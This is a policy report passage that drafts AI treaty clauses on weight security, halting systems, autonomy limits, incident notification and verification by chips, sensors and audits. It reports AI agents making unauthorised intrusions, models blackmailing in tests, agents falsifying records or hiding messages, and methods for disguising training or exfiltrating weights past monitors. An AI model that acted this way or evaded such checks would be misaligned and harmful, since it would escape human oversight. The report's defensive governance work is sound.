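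A more official-sounding proposal came in May 2025 from an expert panel convened by the UN Council of Presidents of the General Assembly. According to the blog post *Governance of the transition to AGI* (dw2, 2025), the council has existed since 1992 and consists of the Assembly's former presidents. The council can advise governments but cannot bind them. The Millennium Project announced the panel's report on 28 May (*High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations*, 2025). The panel included Yoshua Bengio (Glenn, *AGI Governance and the United Nations*, 2025).

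The report proposed international certification of AGI systems, a UN convention on AGI and an international agency. Certification could make audits a condition of operating, the convention could make that condition binding on states, and the agency could check compliance with both. The proposals describe institutions more than daily duties, so negotiators would still have to write the clauses on model weights, shutdown and incidents.

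The UK's safety institute has said that tests cannot yet certify a system as safe, so a certificate could accurately show only that the operator had passed specified tests and audits on a certain date. Scholefield and colleagues report that the researcher Robert Trager and his colleagues propose certifying states instead. An international body would check whether each state enforced common standards, and certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. This would give governments a reason to supervise their companies, but one careless company could threaten its whole country's trade.

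The certifiers would also need a usable definition of AGI. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, a review for the same council, Glenn (2026) describes early AGI as "equaling or surpassing human intelligence in diverse cognitive tasks". That is too vague to certify against, so an annex of tests would have to supply the definition.

A convention could take a long time to produce precise duties. The UN climate convention entered into force in 1994, but its first protocol with binding targets did so only in 2005. The legal scholars José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas recommend listing the protocols at the start, with a timetable for negotiating them. Protocols on shutdown and incident notification should probably come first, since they depend least on agreement about what AGI is.

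### Security of the weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can remove its safety filters and run it where no institute will test it. A treaty could require the following:

> Each State party shall ensure that operators keep the weights of listed systems only at declared sites, that no person acting alone can copy them, and that outgoing connections from those sites stay below the limit in Annex C. No State party shall steal the weights of another party's listed systems or help anyone else do so.

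The limit on connections is easy to measure. If the weights fill two terabytes and the site can send out at most ten megabits a second, copying them over the network would take about 18.5 days. Text answers need much less capacity, so the operator could still serve many customers. Inspectors could also test the limit by hiring a team to try to smuggle out a marked dummy file of the same size.

A thief could still carry the weights out on a disk, and the theft might go unnoticed. The promise not to steal weights would be even harder to check, although it would cover some of the most capable thieves, the parties' own intelligence services.

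The clause also cannot protect weights that a developer has already published, so the treaty would have to require an audit before anyone publishes the weights of a listed system.

### Authority to stop

The redraft in the first section required operators to halt all running copies within 15 minutes. Someone must also have clear authority to give the order, and some companies have not decided who that is.

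> The operator shall keep at least one trained officer on duty at all times who can halt a listed system without anyone's approval. No one shall dismiss or punish an officer for a halt ordered in good faith. The operator may restart the system only with the written consent of the national authority.

The agreement should make it easier to stop a system than to restart it. To test this, an inspector could pick an officer and an hour at random, then time how long the officer takes to stop the system. The company that provides the computing power should have its own way to cut the system off, in case the operator refuses to stop it or has lost access.

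Halting a system becomes dangerous once hospitals or power companies depend on it. An officer who expects a halt to cause deaths will hesitate, perhaps for longer than the emergency allows. The treaty should therefore require essential services to practise working without the system, so the state would have to place obligations on those services as well as on the AI company.

Scholefield and colleagues want their treaty to cover military systems as well, but the state would then both operate the system and decide whether it may restart. Another state could not easily verify a halt without learning something about the first state's defences.

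### Limits on autonomous operation

A system that asks permission for every step is safe in one sense but of little use. A treaty could instead list the actions that always require a person's approval:

> Each State party shall ensure that no listed system can, without a person's prior approval, copy its weights, train or alter another AI system, acquire passwords or computing power, or send commands to essential infrastructure. Operators shall enforce these limits by technical means that the system cannot change.

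To meet this clause, the operator would have to withhold the passwords and network access that the forbidden action needs, because the system might ignore an instruction not to take it. Inspectors could then try the action from the system's account to see whether it failed.

*Treaty-Following AI*, a legal article on agents that act for states, suggests other activities that an agreement could limit, including AI research that runs too fast for people to control, hidden communication between agents, and support for coups. Hidden communication would be hard to inspect because two agents could embed messages in ordinary-looking text.

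Human approval also loses its value when there is too much to approve. A person who handles 1,000 requests in an eight-hour shift has less than 29 seconds for each. The operator should record how long each decision took and how often the person refused. If the records showed thousands of approvals and no refusals, inspectors would have reason to insert a test request that anyone paying attention should reject.

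Even strict limits on dangerous actions do not prevent a society from gradually handing its ordinary decisions to AI. The Existential Risk Observatory leaves this loss of human power out of its treaty proposal and suggests a later framework convention might address it.

### A notification clause in full

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for warnings about AI incidents. The White House document did not specify how it would work, which agencies would run it or which incidents would require its use, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026). In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that each side would be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents, as Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports. A treaty clause would have to be more exact:

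> This article applies when a listed system, without its operator's permission, enters someone else's computer system, copies its own weights, or keeps running for more than 15 minutes after an order to stop. It also applies when someone steals the weights, or when the system's actions cause death, serious injury or the interruption of an essential service. The operator shall review the records of every listed system daily. Discovery occurs when a staff member, a monitoring tool or an outside complaint first gives the operator evidence of an incident, even if the cause is unknown. The operator shall notify its national authority within six hours of discovery. Within 24 hours of discovery, the State party shall notify the treaty's agency and the permanent contact point of every state, party or not, where people or computers are known to be affected. If the system is still out of control, or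 threatens an essential service or the command of nuclear weapons, the operator shall notify the authority immediately and the State party shall pass on the notice within one hour. If the incident threatens the command of nuclear weapons, each contact point shall inform its head of government at once. The first notice shall give the time of the incident and of its discovery, the name of the system and its operator, what the system did, which computers it reached, whether all copies have stopped, and what the recipients should do. It need not contain weights, source code or trade secrets. The State party shall send an update every 24 hours until all copies have stopped, and a full report within 30 days. The parties shall impose no sanction for an incident notified on time. If an operator misses a deadline, the State party shall suspend its licence until outside auditors have examined its records.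 If a State party misses one, the agency shall inspect its national authority and report to all parties.

The kinds of incident that would trigger use of the American-Chinese channel are open to dispute. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, asked several specialists what the channel might cover. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested an AI agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

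Chan's trigger would produce fewer notices, but it might have excluded the intrusion at Hugging Face, where the known damage was limited. Paragraph 1 includes unauthorised access because it often comes before harm. The clause applies only to listed systems so that the agency does not receive more reports than it can handle.

When a reporting deadline starts matters as much as how long it is. *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (陈, 2026), a text from Chinese state television, reports that in the Australian case OpenAI noticed its agent's June intrusion only during a review in August. The company notified the government on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion, and at least 44 of those days had passed before the review found it. A deadline of 24 hours from discovery would have brought the notice forward by nine to 39 days, depending on the discovery date, and daily reviews might have brought it forward by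 much more.

These obligations might also have helped with the Hugging Face intrusion, which OpenAI took nine days to trace to its own agents. A daily review could have found evidence by 12 July, making the notice due by 13 July, the last day of the intrusion. This assumes that the reviewer would have understood what the records showed. A system able to falsify its records could also defeat the review, so operators should keep a second copy where the system cannot alter it.

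As Triolo told VOA, both governments would need to legally require major AI companies to report serious incidents before they could agree on a threshold for telling each other about them. He expected the channel to need technical staff and thought its durability would depend on how it protected sensitive information. The exclusions in paragraph 5 are meant to address this concern, but even a list of affected computers may reveal how a state found the intrusion.

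A prompt notice may also reduce the risk of retaliation. A government that finds a foreign agent in its networks cannot easily tell an accident from an attack, and may assume it was an attack. If the other state reports the agent first and explains how to remove it, that is some evidence that nobody sent it on purpose, though a state could also use a notice to disguise a failed operation.

### Joint emergency response

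A state that receives a warning may be unable to act on it alone, because copies of the system may be running in other countries.

> Within two hours of a request from an affected state, each State party shall order data centres on its territory to search for the system named in the request, halt any copy they find and preserve its records. The parties shall practise this together every year.

This duty falls on states that may have had no part in causing the incident. The exercises would show how well those states perform it by recording when each request arrived and when the data centres acted. Li Yan (李) proposes in *中美AI博弈｜從斷鏈走向智能向善 為何需建立安全紅線？* that China and the United States cooperate on notification of major incidents and on exercises for extreme risks. Li directs a technology institute at the think tank where Liu Chong works, so both ideas have some support close to the Chinese government.

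Data centres would search for copies of an AI system faster if they already knew their customers. Scholefield and colleagues would require them to check customers' identities and report how much computation each customer used. A copy running on hijacked home computers would escape these checks. The clause also doesn't let a foreign team enter another state's networks, a power governments would probably refuse to grant. A party that received a request and did nothing could therefore delay the whole response.

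### Building the treaty into the agents

All these duties rely on people to watch the system and act in time. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states also build their AI agents to refuse orders that would breach a treaty. Before acting, an agent would compare its government's order, and the steps it planned to take, with the text of a designated treaty. It would refuse if either would violate the text, and otherwise carry out the order.

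The proposal responds to the danger of AI "henchmen", agents that are loyal to a government but indifferent to the law. Human officials sometimes refuse an unlawful order or leak it to a journalist, and they may fear prosecution. A henchman would have none of these restraints. It might also break a treaty without being ordered to, because it judged that this would benefit its government, which could then deny responsibility. *Treaty-Following AI* cites experiments in which machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did.

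A treaty-following agent, if it worked, would let a state make promises that are harder to break, and other states might need fewer intrusive inspections. The article would also attribute the agents' acts to the state that deployed them, so a government could not escape responsibility by blaming its software.

The agent itself would interpret the treaty first. It could use the general rules of the Vienna Convention, which start from the ordinary meaning of the words in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose. Alternatively, the parties could write special rules of interpretation and create a tribunal for disputed cases. A tribunal would probably be necessary because agents might interpret the same treaty differently. For example, if a treaty prohibited attacks on hospitals' computers, an American and a Chinese agent might disagree about whether a government's order to map a hospital's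 network was preparation for an attack.

There are several objections:

- The proposal assumes a solution to the problem that the treaty is meant to manage. *Treaty-Following AI* acknowledges that it is difficult to make AI systems reliably obey any particular set of constraints. In tests, leading models have resorted to blackmail despite direct orders not to.
- Other states would have to verify that the agents in use were the ones they had tested. A government could show inspectors a compliant agent and run a different one elsewhere.
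- A state may lawfully suspend a treaty in response to a serious breach by another party. If the government could tell its agents that this had happened, it could lie to them. If only a tribunal could do so, the state might be unable to respond in time.
- The article deals with agents deployed by states and leaves those of private companies aside. The agents in the incidents of 2026 belonged to companies.

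An agent that may refuse its government's orders also creates a new control problem. It must never be allowed to refuse an order to stop, even if it concludes that stopping would breach the treaty. With that exception, designing agents to follow the treaty could be a useful extra safeguard, but it could not replace technical limits that work whether or not the agent cooperates.

### When nobody can show that control is possible

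The clauses so far assume that operators can keep a very capable system under control if they try hard enough, which may be false. The Chinese AI researcher Zeng Yi told People's Daily (2026) that today's method of training models on human feedback will probably not work for superintelligence. He would rather slow development a little to make it safe, and he wants an international body with the power to act.

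A state that has promised to control an AI system would have little legal excuse if control proved impossible. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state may plead force majeure when an irresistible force or unforeseen event makes it materially impossible to keep an obligation. The plea fails if the state's own conduct caused the situation or if the state had accepted the risk. A government that licensed a system after scientists had warned that nobody could guarantee control would find it hard to show that neither exception applied, though holding the government responsible would not stop the system.

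A treaty could avoid this by making operation conditional:

> No State party shall permit anyone to operate a listed system unless the operator has shown, to the standard in Annex D, that people can direct, correct and stop it. If the operator can no longer show this, the State party shall halt every copy within 24 hours and place the weights under seal.

A state can keep this promise even if nobody knows how to control the system, as long as it halts the system while it still can. Uncertainty about control is then a reason not to run the system. Under a duty to make reasonable efforts, a state that ran the system could cite the same uncertainty as a defence.

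Annex D would be the hardest part to negotiate. Miotti and Wasil would like developers to explain how their systems reach conclusions, but they accept that developers cannot do so in practice. Requiring such an explanation would therefore ban every listed system, including useful ones that have done no harm, while accepting a developer's written assurance would change very little.

A standard between these extremes could require testing the controls as if the system were hostile. A team of experts would take the system's place, with its tools and permissions, and try to copy the weights or prevent a shutdown. The operator would pass if its staff stopped the team every time. This test doesn't require understanding the system's goals, but it does require experts at least as resourceful as the system, which nobody could assume for a superintelligence. The clause would therefore amount to a ban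 on running any system beyond the testers' abilities.

The clause would come too late for some systems. If a developer has published the weights, a state cannot seal them. It can only help other states find copies and forbid data centres on its territory to run the system. If people have already lost control of the system, the state still owes notification and assistance, and perhaps compensation. Even a halt ordered in time leaves the sealed weights intact, and an operator could restart the system from a single hidden copy.

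## Technical studies of verification

To check whether a state is obeying clauses like these, inspectors need evidence from inside its data centres. The owners have good reason to keep inspectors out, because rivals and foreign governments would pay a great deal for a company's model weights, training methods and customer records. Few governments would sign a treaty that made their own companies hand these over. Two long reports examine how one state could check another's compliance without learning its secrets, and in 2026 researchers tested some of the methods the reports propose.

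### What inspectors would have to establish

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, reviewed the published research and interviewed 18 experts. RAND, an American research institute, released the result as a working paper, before formal peer review. It covers only AI work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months, and it divides the inspectors' task into four claims that they must check:

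1. The operator really did the work it declared.
2. That work complied with the rules.
3. The declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
4. The state has no large undeclared data centres.

A state that wanted to cheat would look for whichever claim inspectors were worst at checking, so the strength of the whole system depends largely on its weakest check. For example, perfect records from declared sites would be of little use if nobody could find hidden sites.

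To keep material confidential, Baker and colleagues want sealed computers to process it and release only a short result, such as "pass" or "fail". The UK's AI Security Institute has tried something similar in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that makes privacy software. They used security features in existing chips to run confidential safety tests.

The paper describes six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle check all four claims by itself. One layer uses features inside AI chips, two use separate devices around the chips, and three rely on people.

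### Features built into chips

A chip can help verify its own use. With a feature called secure boot, it runs only approved system software. This software can record which code, data and model produced each result, and sign the record with a secret key. Confidential computing keeps each party's data encrypted and decrypts it only for a program that both parties have approved. Inspectors could then test a model without seeing its weights or showing the company the test questions.

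These features could reveal a false declaration, or undeclared work on a known chip. To deal with hidden data centres, manufacturers could also build chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a licence.

This layer gives the most complete picture of what a chip computes, and inspectors would see little beyond the signed records. But a security flaw could expose the company's secrets or make the records worthless. Nvidia, Google, Huawei and other companies have built or announced versions of confidential computing, but Baker and colleagues doubt that today's versions would withstand attacks by a determined state. They cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in such features from Intel and AMD.

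Engineers usually cannot fix a flaw in a chip's hardware after the chip is made. Replacing 4 million chips, roughly the number Nvidia shipped to data centres in 2023, would cost about $120 billion at $30,000 each. Chinese and American inspectors would also each have to trust chips designed by the other country's companies.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a MIRI report by Scher and Thiergart (2024), describes how a chip could also prove roughly where it is. The chip would exchange signed messages with servers in several countries, and the response times would limit how far away it could be. A reply within 10 milliseconds would put the chip at most about 1,500 kilometres from the server, because no signal travels faster than light. Inspectors would learn the chip's general location without visiting it, as long as nobody had extracted its secret key.

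### Devices around the chips

Separate monitoring devices let inspectors check a data centre's work without having to trust its chips. Network taps record a random sample of the data that passes between the chips or servers. Inspectors can compare these records with the traffic that the declared work should have produced. A mismatch could mean that the operator misreported its work or also ran something it didn't declare.

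Taps handle some of the most sensitive data in the building, so a hidden transmitter in one would be a serious security risk. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on one simple, public design, keep the devices off the internet and dismantle a random sample of them. The strongest version of the tap records all communication between chips. Companies would have to redesign the hardware next to the chips to use it, and the software to analyse the records is not yet complete. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about a secure processor attached to each chip, which could save snapshots of the chip's memory for comparison with the declared work. They think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

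Sensors that measure power, temperature or electromagnetic signals would give inspectors another way to check whether the declared work accounts for all the activity in a data centre. They don't directly collect model weights or customer data, although detailed readings can reveal a model's design. The sensors can be simple, but precise measurement might require one for every chip, which would mean millions of them.

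### What the sensor tests of 2026 found

The tests suggest that sensors are better at identifying what kind of work a chip is doing than at measuring how much. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded the current drawn by a single Nvidia H200 chip. Their 930 five-second recordings covered 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Software distinguished training, inference (running a trained model) and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were new to it.

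In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) disguised training as inference in four ways. Software that analysed the supply current still caught at least 99 per cent of the training in three of them. In the fourth, detection fell to between 48 and 88 per cent, until an additional test raised it to at least 98 per cent. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, relied on readings that the chips themselves report. Kimpson puts the accuracy of these readings at 98 per cent for ordinary work and 43 per cent against the hardest disguise. Inspectors would also have less reason to trust them, because the operator controls the chips.

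These detectors learn from examples of training, so they may miss training that is disguised in a new way. Kimpson instead recorded only permitted work on an H200 and trained software to flag anything that looked different. The software caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within a day's recordings, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

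The method depends on honest and complete recordings of the permitted work. If something is missing from them, the monitor may raise constant alarms, which inspectors would notice. But some faults in the recordings cause the monitor to miss training without any sign of a problem. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors witness the recordings, spread them over several days and regularly run known training to check that the monitor detects it.

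The experiment used one chip and a very small model, and the chip was idle for most of the 8.8 hours. At the same false-alarm rate, 10,000 chips, each with such a monitor, would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors would need a way to combine the readings or to investigate only some of the alarms.

A single meter on a building's power supply would be much easier to manage. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated such a meter in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. In a large training run, many chips calculate together and then exchange results, about once a second, so the building's power use follows a regular rhythm. The simulated meter detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

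The researchers also tried eight ways of disguising training, of which only one worked well. It hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the meter still detected at least 87 per cent of runs disguised this way. In small-scale experiments, this method also required 93 to 267 per cent more computation to train a model to the same standard, though a state might accept the extra computation for an important project. The simulation results still need to be confirmed in a real data centre.

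Measuring the amount of computation is harder, because an operation does not have a fixed energy cost. The cost depends on the format of the numbers, their values and the chip's voltage. Inspectors must allow for an honest operator whose work happens to use a lot of energy, and that allowance could also cover hidden work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate the largest amount that the energy readings could leave undetected:

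> hidden operations = (uncertainty in the energy of the declared work + uncertainty in the energy of everything else, such as idling) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

Hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free, so the true limit is the smaller of the two amounts. On an Nvidia A100 chip, a declared operation on 16-bit numbers used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while a hidden operation on 8-bit numbers could use as little as 0.51 picojoules.

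In the worst case, the power readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's full capacity in its declared number format. This bound can exceed 1 because the chip processes 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones. It fell to 0.059 under the most restrictive conditions, which included re-running the declared work. A power meter alone therefore could not enforce a limit set in FLOP, but it could be useful alongside other checks.

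### People as a source of evidence

Large AI projects need many people, any of whom might reveal a violation. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors, not counting Microsoft staff, and Google DeepMind's paper on Gemini listed 1,254. Baker and colleagues propose whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence work as three separate layers. Each could produce evidence on all four claims.

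In a whistleblower programme, employees could confidentially read parts of their employer's declaration and tell inspectors if something was wrong. Regular private meetings would make it harder for a government to tell who had reported a problem, and rewards could encourage employees to report. In interviews, inspectors would look for inconsistencies in what employees said. Both methods could expose trade secrets, so Baker and colleagues would limit questions to a narrow list agreed in advance.

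Intelligence agencies can check on another country without its cooperation, and governments already use them to do so. But a government may be unwilling to show its evidence to other parties, for fear of revealing how its agencies collected it. Countries with weaker agencies would have to rely on countries with stronger ones, whose spying could expose far more than the treaty was meant to reveal.

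Whistleblowing and interviews could start much sooner than the technical methods because they need no new hardware. Scher and Thiergart think they would probably be effective, while Baker and colleagues, in a RAND paper, call their reliability unclear. The more cautious view seems wiser for a state that can select its staff carefully and punish them severely. The asylum clause in MIRI's draft agreement would help only those who managed to leave. AI may also weaken these methods by reducing the number of people a large project needs.

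### One data centre, from declaration to finding

Suppose a company declares a data centre with 10,000 H100 chips to a treaty agency. The company says it used the chips during the month under review to serve an approved model to customers and to train a smaller one. The steps in this example come from the two reports and later technical proposals.

Inspectors first compare the chips' serial numbers with the declaration and install cameras so that nobody can remove chips unnoticed. They can check a random sample instead of every chip. If 2 per cent of the declared chips were missing, a sample of 150 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip (1 − 0.98^150). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", although it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous.

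Scher and Thiergart would find undeclared chips by tracking them from the factory instead of searching for the secret buildings that house them, because few factories make advanced chips and developers can increasingly spread training over several sites.

The company must also log its work. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) designed a gateway that calculates a hash of all data entering and leaving a data centre. A hash is a short fingerprint from which nobody can practically reconstruct the original data. Inspectors receive only the hashes. The company keeps the original data, and if it alters the data later, they will no longer match the hashes.

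Each side can watch the other's equipment in the gateway through optical splitters, so neither has to trust a processor that the other supplied. Cankaya and colleagues have not yet built the device. They expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

The inspectors then choose some of the logged work at random and have it re-run. If the training log has 1,000 segments and 5 per cent of them are false, a random sample of 60 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one false segment (1 − 0.95^60). For each sampled segment, the company supplies the code, the data and a snapshot of the model from the start of the segment. These go to a "trusted cluster", a small data centre where the inspectors provide and guard the computers and the company controls what information leaves the building.

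The trusted cluster repeats the calculation and compares the result with the next snapshot in the log. Small differences can arise without cheating, because chips round numbers and may add them in a different order, so the parties need to agree on a tolerance. They can check the model's answers to customers in the same way. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if one record in 1,000 were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, regardless of the total number of records.

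A match shows that the declared work took place, but not that the treaty allows it, so the cluster must also test the models for the abilities that the treaty restricts. How useful this test is depends on the treaty's limits, because a company can fully comply with a badly chosen one.

Finally, the inspectors add up the time. Over 30 days, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours:

| Use | Chip-hours |
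|---|---|
| Answering customers' requests | 4,300,000 |
| Training the smaller model | 2,300,000 |
| Idle or under repair, as confirmed by sensors | 400,000 |
| Unexplained | 200,000 |

Under the assumptions behind MIRI's draft, a training run would need about 281,000 chip-hours to exceed the draft's upper limit, or 3.9 per cent of the month's total. The unexplained time in one month is less than that, but two such months would provide enough, so inspectors would have to carry unexplained time forward from month to month. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, the same run would take only 0.39 per cent of the month's total. Even in the smaller data centre, the best result from the A100 measurements, 5.9 per cent of capacity, would leave room for a forbidden run if it applied there.

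The agency then reports that the records are consistent or that it has found a discrepancy. A discrepancy may come from a broken sensor or an unplanned but harmless task, so Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which starts an inquiry. Baker and colleagues suggest a series of responses: a request for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary pause and partial penalties. The treaty should set a deadline for each step, because otherwise an operator could keep answering questions while a forbidden run continued.

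Inspectors could count chips and install cameras today, but many of the other verification methods are still hypothetical. Baker and colleagues say that building trusted clusters and detecting faked training records are unsolved problems. Scher and Thiergart conclude that the vast majority of the methods they examined need years of research. They also argue that governments can often make up for missing technology by giving inspectors more access, although this would expose more of the secrets that the technology was meant to protect.

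### Training a model and using one

Large training runs are relatively easy to inspect, because they follow a regular pattern and produce snapshots that inspectors can check against one another. Scher and Thiergart also see promise in limiting the connections between chips. For example, groups of 128 chips could exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with the outside. They could still send text answers to customers but could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors could check the cables and network equipment without seeing any code.

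A finished model is much harder to track. An unauthorised copy with one terabyte of weights would fit into the memory of 13 H100 chips, which hold 80 gigabytes each. MIRI's draft would not require anyone to declare a cluster that small, and the RAND paper covers clusters of thousands of chips. Baker and colleagues think only chip features and network taps might work for small-scale use of advanced models. Such use could fall within a sensor's margin of error, and it might involve too few people for whistleblowing to be reliable.

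Even when inspectors know where every copy of a model is, forbidden use can resemble ordinary use. A sensor might show that a chip is running a model, but it could hardly show whether the model was repairing a hospital's network or attacking it. During the Hugging Face intrusion, a power meter on the chips running OpenAI's agents would probably have shown only that the chips were running inference. Hashes of the agents' traffic might have helped investigators afterwards but would not have stopped the agents.

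Someone or something has to examine requests and answers to distinguish permitted from forbidden use. A sealed computer could do this with a sample of conversations and report only suspected violations. It would make mistakes, because a security engineer and a criminal may ask a model the same question. It would also need access to private conversations, even if no inspector read them.

Inspectors can verify narrower claims more easily. They can compare hashes to check that the model serving customers is the one that passed its safety tests, and re-run a sample of requests to check that this model produced the recorded answers. They can also check that the operator applied any filters the treaty required. These checks do not reveal what an undeclared copy of the model is doing.

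Scher and Thiergart write that many policies depend on monitoring every copy of a model in use, which they consider difficult. They find it most promising to keep the weights inside a well-guarded, closely monitored data centre. The gateway would help, but Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, outgoing traffic from a fully used cluster of 200,000 chips could still hide about 40 megabits of data a second. At that rate, a one-terabyte model could leave in under three days. They expect the amount of hidden data to fall considerably if developers make a model's answers exactly reproducible. Until then, the physical security of the building and the loyalty of its staff would matter as much as the gateway.

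### How much six checks would catch

If each of the six layers independently caught 40 per cent of violations, a figure chosen only for illustration, a violation's chance of escaping all six would be 0.6^6, or about 4.7 per cent. Together the layers would catch about 95 per cent of violations, so several mediocre checks could deter cheating better than one good one.

The result depends heavily on independence:

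| Assumption | Violations caught |
|---|---|
| Six independent checks | 95% |
| Only three of the checks can reach the site | 78% |
| All six work well against careless violators and badly against careful ones | 73% |
| All six succeed or fail together | 40% |

The 78 per cent could apply to a hidden data centre if nobody had yet tracked the chips or built licences into them, because only the three methods that rely on people would then be left. The 73 per cent assumes that half of violations are careless and half are careful, and that each check catches 70 per cent of the careless ones and 10 per cent of the careful ones. Each check still catches 40 per cent on average. Together, the checks catch nearly all the careless violations but only 47 per cent of the careful ones, and a government that breaks a treaty on purpose will probably be careful.

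Baker and colleagues describe the layers as "largely independent" and argue that they can strengthen one another. A state that tampered with chips, for example, would need engineers, who might reveal it. But the layers can share weaknesses. A small, loyal team could defeat all three methods that rely on people. Network taps and sensors both depend on the security of the same building, and inspectors might use the same trusted cluster to analyse both sets of data. A treaty agency should therefore test the layers together, against a team that tries to defeat them all, before relying on a figure like 95 per cent.

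More checks also produce more false accusations. If each of six independent checks wrongly raises an alarm in 5 per cent of inspections, an honest operator will face at least one alarm in 26 per cent of them. If the agency required two checks to agree before it announced a suspected breach, false accusations would fall to about 3 per cent, but the share of violations caught would fall from 95 to 77 per cent. A sensible compromise would let one alarm justify a confidential question and require two for a public accusation.

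### Secrecy, surveillance and concentration of power

The most obvious objection is that inspection gives foreign governments a chance to spy. A tap or sensor might secretly transmit data, and an inspector might remember useful information. Hashes, sealed computers and public designs reduce this risk, and a company can limit how much information leaves a trusted cluster. But few people have tried to break these protections in realistic conditions. A government that could lose its most valuable technology through one mistake may reasonably want years of testing first. Baker and colleagues propose pilot projects and test attacks by expert teams, which companies and governments could begin without a treaty.

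Data centre locations are sensitive too, because an enemy could use a list of them to choose targets. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union nevertheless told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Satellites can already find many large data centres, so declaring them may reveal less than it seems.

Governments could also use the inspectors' tools for general surveillance. Records of a model's use may contain medical questions or political opinions, and a government could use interviews to intimidate researchers. For this reason, Baker and colleagues do not recommend better lie detectors. Their main safeguard is to inspect only large-scale computing, so homes and small companies would not be inspected.

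That safeguard has a drawback, because a dangerous finished model can run on a small cluster. It is also inconsistent with the 16-chip limit in MIRI's draft. The RAND paper provides little evidence that inspectors could verify what happens on clusters that small without being much more intrusive. Governments would have to choose between leaving some small-scale use unchecked and giving inspectors access to many more organisations.

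Verification could also concentrate power. If AI chips stopped working without a licence, whoever issued the licences could disable the chips used by another country's hospitals and businesses, as well as those used for forbidden training runs. If several parties had to approve a shutdown, no government could order one alone, but a violator with a veto could block it. Baker and colleagues mention a milder option, in which each country issues licences for its own chips while inspectors watch. Inspectors would learn about undeclared chips but could not switch them off. Rival powers are more likely to accept this version, but they would need another way to stop any violation they detected.

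## The record of earlier treaties on dangerous technology

Inspectors can determine whether a state is complying with a treaty, but not whether it would have behaved the same way without one. Researchers have tried to measure how much treaties on other subjects change states' behavior, and on average the results are discouraging. The histories of five attempts to control dangerous technologies help explain which clauses mattered.

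### What 224 studies found

The broadest evidence comes from *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022). The team searched 11 databases, screened 24,096 records and found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effects, according to Hoffman in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only about 82 gave enough detail to combine statistically. The analysis covered 53 treaties, according to Nautilus' interview with co-author Mathieu Poirier, *Do International Treaties Work?*.

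The studies measured things as different as trade and child labour, so the researchers converted each result into a Z-statistic:

> Z = estimated effect ÷ standard error of the estimate

The standard error measures how uncertain the estimate is. A Z far from zero suggests that an effect is real, but not that it is large. If researchers measured the same effect in a sample four times as big, Z would typically double. The combined results can therefore show whether treaties tended to work, but not reliably how much good they did.

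Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, while those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security had no measurable effect on average. Poirier and Hoffman add, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, that researchers have studied some of these treaties too little to know whether they work. The synthesis also left out agreements between two countries, so it doesn't cover American-Soviet arms control, the closest precedent for a deal between Washington and Beijing.

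Outside trade and finance, the researchers compared four features of treaty design: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement was associated with better results. By enforcement they meant that a court, committee or other legal authority could impose a specific consequence, such as a financial sanction or expulsion. Their protocol, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, included a planned comparison of enforcement mechanisms, so they probably did not find the pattern by trying many combinations. But the protocol's examples of enforcement also included "naming and shaming", which is much weaker than a fine.

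Trade treaties worked with or without enforcement mechanisms, possibly because a government can respond to a broken trade promise by closing its own market, even without a court order. A state that lost control of an AI system would not automatically face a similar penalty, so an AI treaty would have to create one.

### The problem of who signs

A treaty can look effective because the states that join it were going to comply anyway. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein, 2005) examined a promise that members of the International Monetary Fund can make not to restrict payments for foreign goods and services, using data on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Countries that had made the promise restricted payments in 26 per cent of the yearly observations, compared with 76 per cent for the others.

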